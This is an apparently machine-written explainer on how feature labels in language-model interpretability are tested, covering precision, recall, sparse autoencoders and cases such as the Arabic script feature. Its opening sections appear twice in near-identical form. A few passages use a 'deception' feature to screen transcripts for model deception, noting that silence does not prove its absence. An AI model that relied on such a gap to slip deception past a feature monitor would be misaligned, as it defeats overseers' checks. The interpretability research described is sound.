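# Precision and recall failures of a feature interpretation, and which part of the claim each refutes

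## What a feature's label claims and how its two halves are measured

A feature interpretation is a claim about what one internal signal of a neural network responds to, written as a short description such as "Arabic script" or "days of the week". Writing these descriptions is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand trained networks by working out what each piece does. Since 2023, researchers have often used language models to write them, and a single project can produce hundreds of thousands.

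Such a description can be wrong in two ways. The signal may switch on where the thing described is absent, or stay off where it is present. A signal can make either error without the other. One that responds only to Arabic may still miss half of all Arabic text, and one that responds to all Arabic text may also respond to Hebrew and phone numbers. Anyone who wants to use the signal for detection needs to know which error it makes, because the first makes it unreliable to infer presence when the signal is on, and the second makes it unreliable to infer absence when the signal is off.

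### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, and it changes from token to token.

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to a mix of unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, suspect that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If they are right, labels should describe these combinations, which first have to be found.

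The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. It has two layers. The encoder takes the list of activations x and computes a much larger set of new values from it:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ separately for each i. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these values alone, as a sum

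x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

in which each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total size of the values, and the penalty drives most values to exactly zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million such values on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and on average fewer than 300 of them were nonzero at a token.

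Each fᵢ is an SAE feature. Researchers also use "feature" more broadly for any single number read from a model's activations, whether it comes from a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit. Labels work the same way for all of these.

A feature fires on a token when its value is above some threshold. For an SAE feature, the obvious threshold is zero, because the encoder turns negative values into zero. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, instead count a neuron as active on some top fraction of inputs, such as the top 5%. The choice affects everything that follows, because raising the threshold can only remove firings. A feature that looks indiscriminate at zero may look selective at a higher threshold but miss more of the tokens that fit its label.

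### Where labels come from

The method for writing labels automatically goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The researchers ran 60,000 random text excerpts through GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each of the 307,200 neurons, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, and it wrote a short explanation of what the excerpts had in common. The vast majority of these explanations scored poorly on OpenAI's own test.

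Later pipelines mostly change which examples the labelling model sees. The one in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows it up to ten of a feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure as giving a model a small set of documents from across the feature's range and asking for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, still uses only the top examples and treats the resulting labels as brief anchors for the reader, not definitive names.

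The feature fired on every text in these samples, whatever their mix of strong and weak examples. The labelling model can discard a candidate label that doesn't fit the firings, but it never sees a text that contains the concept and doesn't make the feature fire. So there is some evidence for the label's claim that the concept is present when the feature fires, but almost none that the feature fires when the concept is present. Texts on which the feature doesn't fire come in, if at all, only when somebody tests the finished label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 random texts of this kind per feature, but a random text seldom contains a rare concept, so most of them also provide little evidence about whether the feature fires when the concept is present.

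### One claim, two halves

What exactly would have to be true for a label to be right? Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the strictest answer. They treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for the set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "the year before 2002" and so on without end. In practice a tester approximates this with a finite list, and has to settle questions that the wording leaves open, such as whether "between" includes the two end points (Huang and colleagues decide that it does). The interpretation is then the claim that, for every input q in the test data,

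the feature's activation on q is above zero **if and only if** q belongs to the label's set.

An if-and-only-if is two conditionals bolted together, and they come apart cleanly:

- The "only" claim: if the feature fires, the concept is present.
- The "all" claim: if the concept is present, the feature fires.

If the "only" claim is true, a user of the feature can infer that the concept is present whenever the feature fires. Equivalently, the feature does not fire where the concept is absent. If the "all" claim is true, the user can infer that the concept is absent when the feature does not fire. A researcher who collects examples of deception by gathering whatever activates a "deception" feature is relying on the "only" claim. One who reads a transcript, sees that the feature never fired and concludes that the model was not being deceptive is relying on the "all" claim, and needs quite different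 evidence for it.

An invented example gives the possible outcomes some numbers. Take a text of 1,000,000 tokens. The concept is present on 1,000 of them, the feature fires on 800, and on 600 tokens both things happen at once. Every token then falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | 600 tokens, consistent with both claims | 200 tokens, each refutes the "only" claim |
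| **Feature silent** | 400 tokens, each refutes the "all" claim | 998,800 tokens, consistent with both claims |

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron labeled as firing on years. If it fires on "pizza", that token belongs in the top right cell and refutes the "only" claim, that the neuron fires only on years. If it doesn't fire on "2001", that token belongs in the bottom left cell and refutes the "all" claim, that it fires on all years. Neither error bears on the other claim, so a neuron that fires on a thousand unrelated tokens could still fire on every year.

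Some features satisfy one half of a label's claim and fail the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an SAE feature that fires only on apostrophes but not on all apostrophes. Someone who labeled it "apostrophes" after looking only at where it fires would not have seen the apostrophes it misses.

### Precision and recall

Taken literally, the if-and-only-if fails for almost any feature, since a single bad token sinks it. What people want to know is how badly it fails, and for that they borrow two measures from the study of search engines and classifiers. Treat the feature as a detector of the concept. Then

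precision = P(concept | fires) = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the feature fires

recall = P(fires | concept) = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the concept is present

where the upright bar means "given". In the example precision is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 and recall is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60. Precision measures the "only" claim and reaches 1 when the top right cell is empty. Recall measures the "all" claim and reaches 1 when the bottom left cell is empty.

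Recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires, measures the "all" claim. The share of silent tokens on which the concept is absent is a poor measure for rare concepts, because it is high even when the feature misses many occurrences. In the example, the feature misses two occurrences in five, yet the concept is absent from 998,800 of the 999,200 silent tokens, or 99.96%. The concept is absent from 99.9% of all tokens to begin with, so learning that the feature is silent only lowers the chance of the concept from 0.1% to 0.04%, while learning that it fired raises the chance from 0.1% to 75%. Recall avoids this problem by ignoring tokens where the concept is absent and counting misses as a share of the concept's occurrences.

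To measure precision, one collects texts on which the feature fires and checks whether they contain the concept. To measure recall, one collects texts that contain the concept and checks whether the feature fires. Huang and colleagues measured both for 300 neurons whose labels had scored high on OpenAI's own test. For recall, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each into a sentence, and ran the sentences through the model. For precision, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label. (A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid.) On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test inputs that fitted the label, and 50% of the test inputs on which they fired fitted it. Even labels with high scores therefore failed on both precision and recall. The recall figure might be different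 on natural text, because the test sentences were written to fit the labels.

How common the concept is in the test data affects precision far more than recall. Suppose someone tests the invented feature on a balanced set, half of it tokens with the concept and half without, drawn from the same text. Recall stays at 0.60. But the feature fires on only 200 of the 999,000 concept-free tokens, or 0.02%, so very few of its firings in the balanced set are false, and precision rises from 0.75 to above 0.999. The feature is the same in both tests, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows how common the concept was in the test data.

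### Why papers swap the two words

Huang and colleagues report a "precision" of 0.64 and a "recall" of 0.50, but the definitions above would swap the two numbers. The terms depend on which thing counts as the prediction and which as the truth, and either choice is sensible.

Treating the feature as a detector makes the concept the truth and the firing the prediction. But the label can also serve as the predictor. Given only the words "years between 2000 and 2003", a reader can go through a text and guess where the neuron will fire, and interpretability researchers often test labels by having a language model do this. The firing is then the truth that the guesses are checked against. Precision, the share of positive guesses that are correct, becomes P(fires | concept), and recall, the share of true cases that the guesses cover, becomes P(concept | fires). Oikarinen and colleagues call these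 two framings "simulation" and "classification" and observe that the choice between them is arbitrary. With the counts from the example, treating the label as the predictor gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75.

| Source | Its name for P(concept given fires) | Its name for P(fires given concept) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature as detector (the convention used here) | precision | recall |
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
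| Gao and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

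## What a feature's label claims and how its two halves are measured

A feature interpretation is a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "days of the week", that states what one internal signal of a neural network responds to. Researchers use these descriptions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to understand trained networks by working out what each part does. Since 2023, they have often had language models write the descriptions, and a single project can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

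Such a description can be wrong because the signal switches on where the thing described is absent, or because it stays off where the thing is present. Either error can occur without the other. A signal that responds only to Arabic may still miss half of all Arabic text, and one that responds to all Arabic text may also respond to Hebrew and phone numbers. Anyone who wants to use the signal as an alarm needs to know which error it makes, because the first weakens the inference from an active signal to the thing's presence, and the second weakens the inference from an inactive signal to its absence.

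### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, and it changes from token to token.

Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers suspect that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If so, labels should describe these combinations, which first have to be found.

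The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. It has two layers. The encoder takes the list of activations x and computes a much larger set of new values from it:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ separately for each i. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these values alone, as a sum

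x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

in which each dᵢ is a fixed direction in the space of activations. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total size of the values, and the penalty drives most values to exactly zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million such values on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and on average fewer than 300 of them were nonzero at a token.

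Each fᵢ is an SAE feature. Researchers also use "feature" for any single number read off a model's activations, whether from a neuron, a direction or an SAE unit. Labels work the same way for all of these.

A feature fires on a token when its value is above some threshold. For an SAE feature the obvious threshold is zero, since the encoder sets negative values to zero. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, instead count a neuron as active on some top fraction of inputs, the top 5% for example. Raising the threshold can only remove firings. A feature that fires on many unrelated tokens at zero may fire mostly on tokens that fit its label at a higher threshold, but miss more of the tokens that fit.

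### Where labels come from

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* set the pattern for writing labels automatically. The researchers ran 60,000 random text excerpts through GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they gave the five excerpts with the highest activations to GPT-4, which wrote a short explanation of the neuron's behaviour. They did this for all 307,200 neurons, but the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly on OpenAI's own test.

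Later pipelines mostly change which examples the labelling model sees. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows it up to ten of a feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure as showing a small set of documents from across the feature's range and asking for a description of 10 to 20 tokens. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, uses only the top examples and treats the resulting labels as brief reference points for the reader rather than definitive names.

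The feature fired, whether strongly or weakly, on every text in these samples. The labelling model can discard a candidate label that does not fit these texts, but it is never shown a text where the concept is present and the feature does not fire. The samples therefore provide some evidence that the concept is present when the feature fires, but almost none that the feature fires when the concept is present. Texts on which the feature does not fire are used, if at all, to test the finished label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 such texts per feature, chosen at random, but a random text seldom contains a rare concept, so most of them reveal little about missed occurrences.

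### One claim, two halves

What exactly would have to be true for a label to be right? Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a strict answer. They treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for the set that contains "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003", "the year before 2002" and so on without end. In practice a tester approximates this with a finite list, and has to settle questions that the wording leaves open, such as whether "between" includes the two end points. (Huang and colleagues decide that it does.) The interpretation is then the claim that, for every input q in the test data,

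the feature's activation on q is above zero if and only if q belongs to the label's set.

An if-and-only-if is two conditionals bolted together, and they come apart cleanly:

- The "only" claim: if the feature fires, the concept is present.
- The "all" claim: if the concept is present, the feature fires.

The "only" claim lets a user infer that the concept is present when the feature fires. Equivalently, the feature does not fire where the concept is absent. A researcher who collects examples of deception by gathering whatever activates a "deception" feature is relying on this claim. The "all" claim is equivalent to saying that the concept is absent wherever the feature does not fire. A researcher who reads a transcript, sees no firing and concludes that it contains no deception is relying on the "all" claim, which needs quite different evidence.

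An invented example puts numbers on the possible outcomes. Take a text of 1,000,000 tokens. The concept is present on 1,000 of them, the feature fires on 800, and on 600 tokens both things happen at once. Every token then falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 600 tokens, consistent with both claims | 200 tokens, each of which refutes the "only" claim |
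| Feature silent | 400 tokens, each of which refutes the "all" claim | 998,800 tokens, consistent with both claims |

If a neuron with the years label fires on "pizza", that token goes in the top right cell, while a "2001" that it doesn't fire on goes in the bottom left. Tokens in the top right cell don't bear on the "all" claim, and those in the bottom left don't bear on the "only" claim. A feature with a thousand spurious firings could still fire on every instance of its concept.

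Some features satisfy one half of the claim and fail the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an SAE feature that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Someone who labeled it "apostrophes" after looking only at where it fires would not see the apostrophes it misses.

### Precision and recall

Taken literally, the if-and-only-if fails for almost any feature, since a single bad token sinks it. What people want to know is how badly it fails, and for that they borrow two measures from the study of search engines and classifiers. Treat the feature as a detector of the concept. Then

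precision = P(concept | fires) = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the feature fires

recall = P(fires | concept) = tokens with both ÷ tokens where the concept is present

where the upright bar means "given". In the example precision is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 and recall is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60. Precision measures the "only" claim and reaches 1 when the top right cell is empty. Recall measures the "all" claim and reaches 1 when the bottom left cell is empty.

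Recall measures the "all" claim because it ignores tokens where the concept is absent and counts the misses against the concept's occurrences. The share of silent tokens on which the concept is absent is a poor substitute, since for a rare concept it is high even when the feature misses many occurrences. In the example, that share is 998,800 out of 999,200, or 99.96%, although the feature misses two occurrences in five. The concept is absent from 99.9% of all tokens to begin with, so learning that the feature is silent lowers the chance of the concept only from 0.1% to 0.04%, while learning that it fired raises the chance from 0.1% to 75%.

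To measure precision, one collects texts on which the feature fires and checks whether they contain the concept. To measure recall, one collects texts that contain the concept and checks whether the feature fires. Huang and colleagues did both for 300 neurons that OpenAI had labelled, all with high scores on OpenAI's own test. For recall, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each into a sentence, and ran the sentences through the model containing the neurons. For precision, they searched a large corpus for strings that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the label. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test inputs that fitted the label, and 50% of the test inputs on which they fired fitted it. So even labels that scored well on OpenAI's test had poor precision and recall. The recall figure comes from sentences written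 for the test, and it might be different on natural text.

Precision can also change greatly with how common the concept is in the test data. Suppose the invented feature is tested on a balanced set, half of it tokens with the concept and half without, drawn at random from the same text. Recall stays at about 0.60. The feature fires on only 200 of the 999,000 concept-free tokens, or 0.02%, so the balanced set contains almost no false firings and precision rises from 0.75 to above 0.999. The feature itself is unchanged, so a precision figure means little without the concept's frequency in the test data.

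### Why papers swap the two words

Huang and colleagues report a "precision" of 0.64 and a "recall" of 0.50. The definitions above would swap these two values, because precision and recall depend on which thing counts as the prediction and which as the truth. Either assignment is sensible, so the paper contains no mistake.

Treating the feature as a detector makes the concept the truth and the firing the prediction. These roles can also be reversed, because a reader given only the label "years between 2000 and 2003" can go through a text and guess where the neuron will fire. Researchers often test labels by having a language model do this. The firing is then the truth, and the guesses made from the label are the predictions. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, becomes P(fires | concept). Recall, the share of true cases that are predicted, becomes P(concept | fires).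 Oikarinen and colleagues describe both framings, which they call "simulation" and "classification", and say the choice between them is arbitrary. With the counts from the example, a paper that treats the label as the predictor would report a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75.

The swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence about precision or recall. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that overly broad labels have "good recall but poor precision". Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", with a label that covers every "stop". As a detector of "stop", this feature has good precision because it fires on the word, but poor recall because it does not fire on most other uses of it. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, treats each feature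 as a detector, so its use of "precision" and "recall" is the reverse of Gao's team's.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". A feature is specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the context is present.

| Source | Its word for P(concept given fires) | Its word for P(fires given concept) |
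|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | precision | recall |
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Gao and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

"Sensitivity" is a standard synonym for recall. In statistics and medicine, "specificity" means P(silent | no concept), the share of concept-free cases on which the detector stays silent. Anthropic instead uses the word to mean precision, as *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the later paper, explains. The two measures can differ greatly when a concept is rare. In the invented example, statistical specificity is 998,800 ÷ 999,000, or 0.9998, while precision is 0.75. With ten times as many false firings, precision would fall to 0.23, but statistical specificity would still be 0.998.

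Anthropic has also studied the two halves unevenly. Bricken and colleagues set out to establish both, but put more effort into specificity, which they considered more important for ruling out neurons that respond to unrelated things. The corresponding list in Templeton and colleagues includes specificity and influence on the model's behaviour, but not sensitivity. In this literature, evidence that a feature is "specific" therefore bears on the "only" claim but not the "all" claim.

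### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A toy case from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how the wording of a label decides which half fails. A vision model looks at six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One neuron fires on the first three and on nothing else. The right label is evidently "pet", but suppose a researcher tries out some others:

| Label | Precision | Recall | What goes wrong |
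|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | silent on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | fires on the cat |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | fires on both dogs |

(The figures follow the detector convention, although the original prints them with the column headings swapped.) The neuron behaves the same way in every row. The "all" claim fails for "animal" because the label is too broad, and animals often appear where the neuron does not fire. "Dog" is too narrow, so the neuron fires where there is no dog, which refutes the "only" claim.

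Neither number is enough on its own, as extreme labels show. For this neuron, the label "the cat in the second photograph" has perfect recall but is useless. The label "picture" has perfect precision, because everything the neuron fires on is a picture. A procedure that grades labels only on examples where the feature fires will therefore never penalize one for being too broad, so it needs another guard against vagueness. The prompts in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a system for generating labels, show a judging model a proposed label with examples of the feature firing, and tell it to be wary of labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words". This catches the vaguest labels but may not catch "animal", which is a clear word that covers too much.

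### The Arabic script feature

The best-documented early case of a feature with strong support for one half of its label's claim and patchy support for the other comes from Bricken and colleagues. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a very small language model and closely studied a handful whose concepts a computer program can recognise. Arabic script suits this well because its characters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The program scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole.

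Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the feature's precision is 0.81. A feature that fired at random would have a precision of 0.0013, so a token is more than 600 times as likely to be Arabic when this feature fires. About one firing in five is on a token that isn't Arabic, mostly when the feature is weakly active.

Those two percentages do not determine recall. The missing ingredient is the firing rate, the share of all tokens on which the feature fires:

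recall = precision × firing rate ÷ share of tokens with the concept

Two features labeled "Arabic script" could have the same precision, 0.81, but very different recall. If the concept share is 0.0013, a feature that fires on one token in a thousand has a recall of about 0.62, and one that fires on one in ten thousand has a recall of about 0.06.

Testing the "all" claim requires looking at Arabic text on which the feature does not fire. In a random set of examples, Bricken and colleagues found five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", on which it did not fire. These five misses refute the strict claim, but the miss rate cannot be calculated from them alone. The model's vocabulary also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature then typically fires only on the second, while a different feature fires on the first. The missed prefixes have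 a similar explanation, because another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places.

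## When the feature fires without the concept

About one in five firings of the Arabic script feature is on a token that isn't Arabic. Each one refutes the claim that the feature fires only on Arabic script, so a user who sees the feature fire can't be sure the token is Arabic.

False firings don't refute the "all" claim, and for some jobs that claim is enough. Suppose a reviewer closely reads only the transcripts on which a "deception" feature fires. False firings waste the reviewer's time, but if the "all" claim holds, the reviewer still reads every deceptive transcript.

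### One counterexample or a rate

Researchers usually defend a weaker claim than the strict "only" claim. Bricken and colleagues claim that the context is "usually present" when a feature is on, and Templeton and colleagues claim that it is "reliably present". Both claims are about a rate, so a single counterexample is little evidence against them. If a feature's precision is 0.99 and a tester checks 100 random firings, the chance of finding at least one false firing is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Finding no false firings is also inconclusive, because that would happen about one time in twenty even if the feature's precision were 0.97.

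Ten false firings on unrelated tokens lower precision exactly as much as ten on Hebrew text. The Hebrew ones are more worrying, because they suggest that the label is systematically wrong and that precision would fall sharply on a corpus with a lot of Hebrew. So a counterexample is worth following up even when precision looks fine. The tester can write more texts like it and see whether the feature fires on those too.

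### Labels that name one of several meanings

Polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated things, produce the worst false firings. If the label names only one of those things, every firing on the others is false. One neuron responds to Korean text, HTTP requests and other things, so it would fail this way under the label "Korean text". Bricken and colleagues found that the neuron whose activity most resembles that of the Arabic script feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic is only a small part of that mixture, so the neuron would fail the same way under the label "Arabic script".

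A shortage of neurons is one suspected reason that training produces polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues illustrate another with a toy example in which a model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron than with one that fires in a single context. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three tokens in the others, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both, and the label "A" has a precision of one half for that neuron.

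Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how exclusively features respond to what their labels name in *FADE*. They had a language model read natural texts from across a feature's range of activations and rate whether the labelled concept was absent, partly present or clearly present. They dropped the middle group, computed the feature's precision at every possible activation threshold, and averaged the results into a score they call "purity", weighting each threshold by the recall it added. One feature with low purity responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. Another has a label that correctly names its main concept, but its purity is low because it also responds to other concepts.

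Average purity was 0.61 across 1,000 randomly chosen neurons of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and 0.69 across 1,000 SAE features from the same layer. SAEs are meant to separate mixed meanings, but they helped only a little on this measure.

Unlike precision, purity also falls when a feature misses instances of its concept. Suppose a feature never fires falsely but misses 40% of the concept's occurrences, and half the texts in the test sample contain the concept. Precision is 1 at every threshold above zero, but those thresholds capture only 60% of the occurrences. The other 40% are captured only at a threshold of zero, where every text counts as a firing and precision is 0.5. Purity is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though the feature never fires falsely. A low purity score is a reason to look for false firings, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

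### Labels narrower than the concept

A feature can also have one coherent meaning that is broader than its label. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. "Python typos" would have been a reasonable first label, but the feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It did not fire on typos in English prose, which fit the label "typos in code". However, it also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they interpreted it as representing a broad variety of errors in code.

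A feature's firings on division by zero are false if the feature is labelled "typos in code" but correct if it is labelled "errors in code". False firings of this kind come from the label rather than the feature, so a better labeller should cause fewer of them. Consistent with this, Puri and colleagues found that average purity was 0.61 when a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote the labels and 0.73 when GPT-4o did.

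It isn't always clear whether a feature has one broad meaning or several separate ones. If a feature fires on both typos and divisions by zero, someone who hasn't thought of "errors in code" as a concept that covers both might label it polysemantic.

### Weak firings

Strong firings are much more likely to be correct than weak ones. Bricken and colleagues found that 25% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature barely fires are Arabic, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5. Some of the remaining tokens may be misclassified, because the test doesn't count spaces and punctuation inside an Arabic sentence as Arabic script. Arabic text accounted for most of the feature's total activation. Their Hebrew feature is also precise at high activations but fires weakly on other things, especially other languages with their own scripts.

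To test whether this pattern holds beyond a few hand-picked features, the researchers ran a blinded comparison. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored examples from each interval separately against a hypothesis about the whole feature. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron got 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis. The median interval of an SAE feature got 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

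The hypotheses fitted intervals of strong activation better than intervals of weak activation. Some features were consistent over their whole range, while others were consistent over the top 60% and deteriorated quickly below that. These scores can't be read as precision, because the rubric also covered the scorer's confidence and whether the feature's effect on the model's output made sense. The median also somewhat overstates how well the features did, because it gives each interval equal weight, although most of a feature's firings are weak and fall into the lowest intervals.

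No simple program can recognise more abstract concepts in a text, so Templeton and colleagues wrote a rubric for how well a text matches a feature's description and had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, apply it. They tested about 1,000 activations of each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Opus judged the texts with the strongest activations to be highly consistent with the description, and its grades declined as activations weakened. The researchers had picked these four features for their straightforward meanings, so texts that activate a typical feature may well match its description less closely.

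They offer several explanations for the weak firings. The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present. Weak firings would then be wrong more often, and a user could treat a weak activation as a low probability. Alternatively, a feature may respond most to central examples of a concept and a little to related ones. The bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part, which are loosely related to tunnels. In that case, many "false" firings count as false only because the label sets a sharp boundary on a concept that is a matter of degree.

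The remaining explanations treat weak firings as errors. The SAE may fail to separate neighbouring features cleanly. Bricken and colleagues describe a version of this in which the direction the SAE learned is at a slight angle to the correct one. Interference may also occur inside the model itself, where directions in a crowded space overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.2, an activation of 10 along one adds 2 along the other, and a feature aligned with the second direction may fire weakly on an unrelated concept. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations.

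More than one of these explanations could be true of the same feature. The content of the weak firings helps to tell them apart. If the feature fades gradually, they should be on related concepts, whereas interference can produce firings on unrelated ones. Templeton and colleagues often found that weak firings kept some connection to the label. They aren't very concerned about the rest, on the grounds that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. This is much more reassuring for someone studying the model than for someone whose alarm goes off whenever the activation is above zero, because a weak firing triggers that alarm just as a strong one does.

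### Labels written from one dataset

Strong firings can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and looked for patterns in the sentences that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, while those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

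A researcher with only the Quora data could reasonably have labeled this neuron "questions about what a song means", but that label doesn't fit the strongest examples in the other two datasets. The neuron wasn't unusual, since the annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

The researchers trace part of the illusion to the datasets. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. A neuron's top sentences are the ones that lie furthest along its direction, and these differ from region to region. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far edge of a region tend to resemble one another whether or not the neuron's direction means anything. Annotators add to the illusion because people are good at finding patterns. One annotator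 found patterns at nearly three times the rate of another.

In a control experiment, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most, 14% of the sets drawn at random, and 82% of the sets that lay furthest along a randomly chosen direction in the activation space. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a pattern in the top ten examples is poor evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

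The study also found some evidence of stable meanings in BERT. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron and word pairs within a single dataset. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9%, but that is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Labels can also fail in the other direction. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) found that many features with labels about content don't fire when the same content appears in Serbian.

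The BERT experiments used whole sentences and only the ten strongest examples per dataset, so they don't give a precision for any label. But they show that a label's precision on one dataset may not hold on another, even among the strongest firings.

### Repairs and their price

If the label is too narrow, widening it turns some false firings into correct ones, but the "all" claim then covers more cases. Once the label is "errors in code", the feature should fire on every kind of code error. Templeton and colleagues suspect that it doesn't, because many other features probably represent other kinds. Widening also doesn't help with a truly polysemantic neuron, because a label broad enough to cover citations, HTTP requests and Korean is hardly narrower than "text".

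For such neurons it makes more sense to list the meanings separately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) introduces a method that automates this. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by similarity of content, and uses a language model to label each cluster. OpenAI had marked one GPT-2 neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM gave it labels about quantities and time periods, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles.

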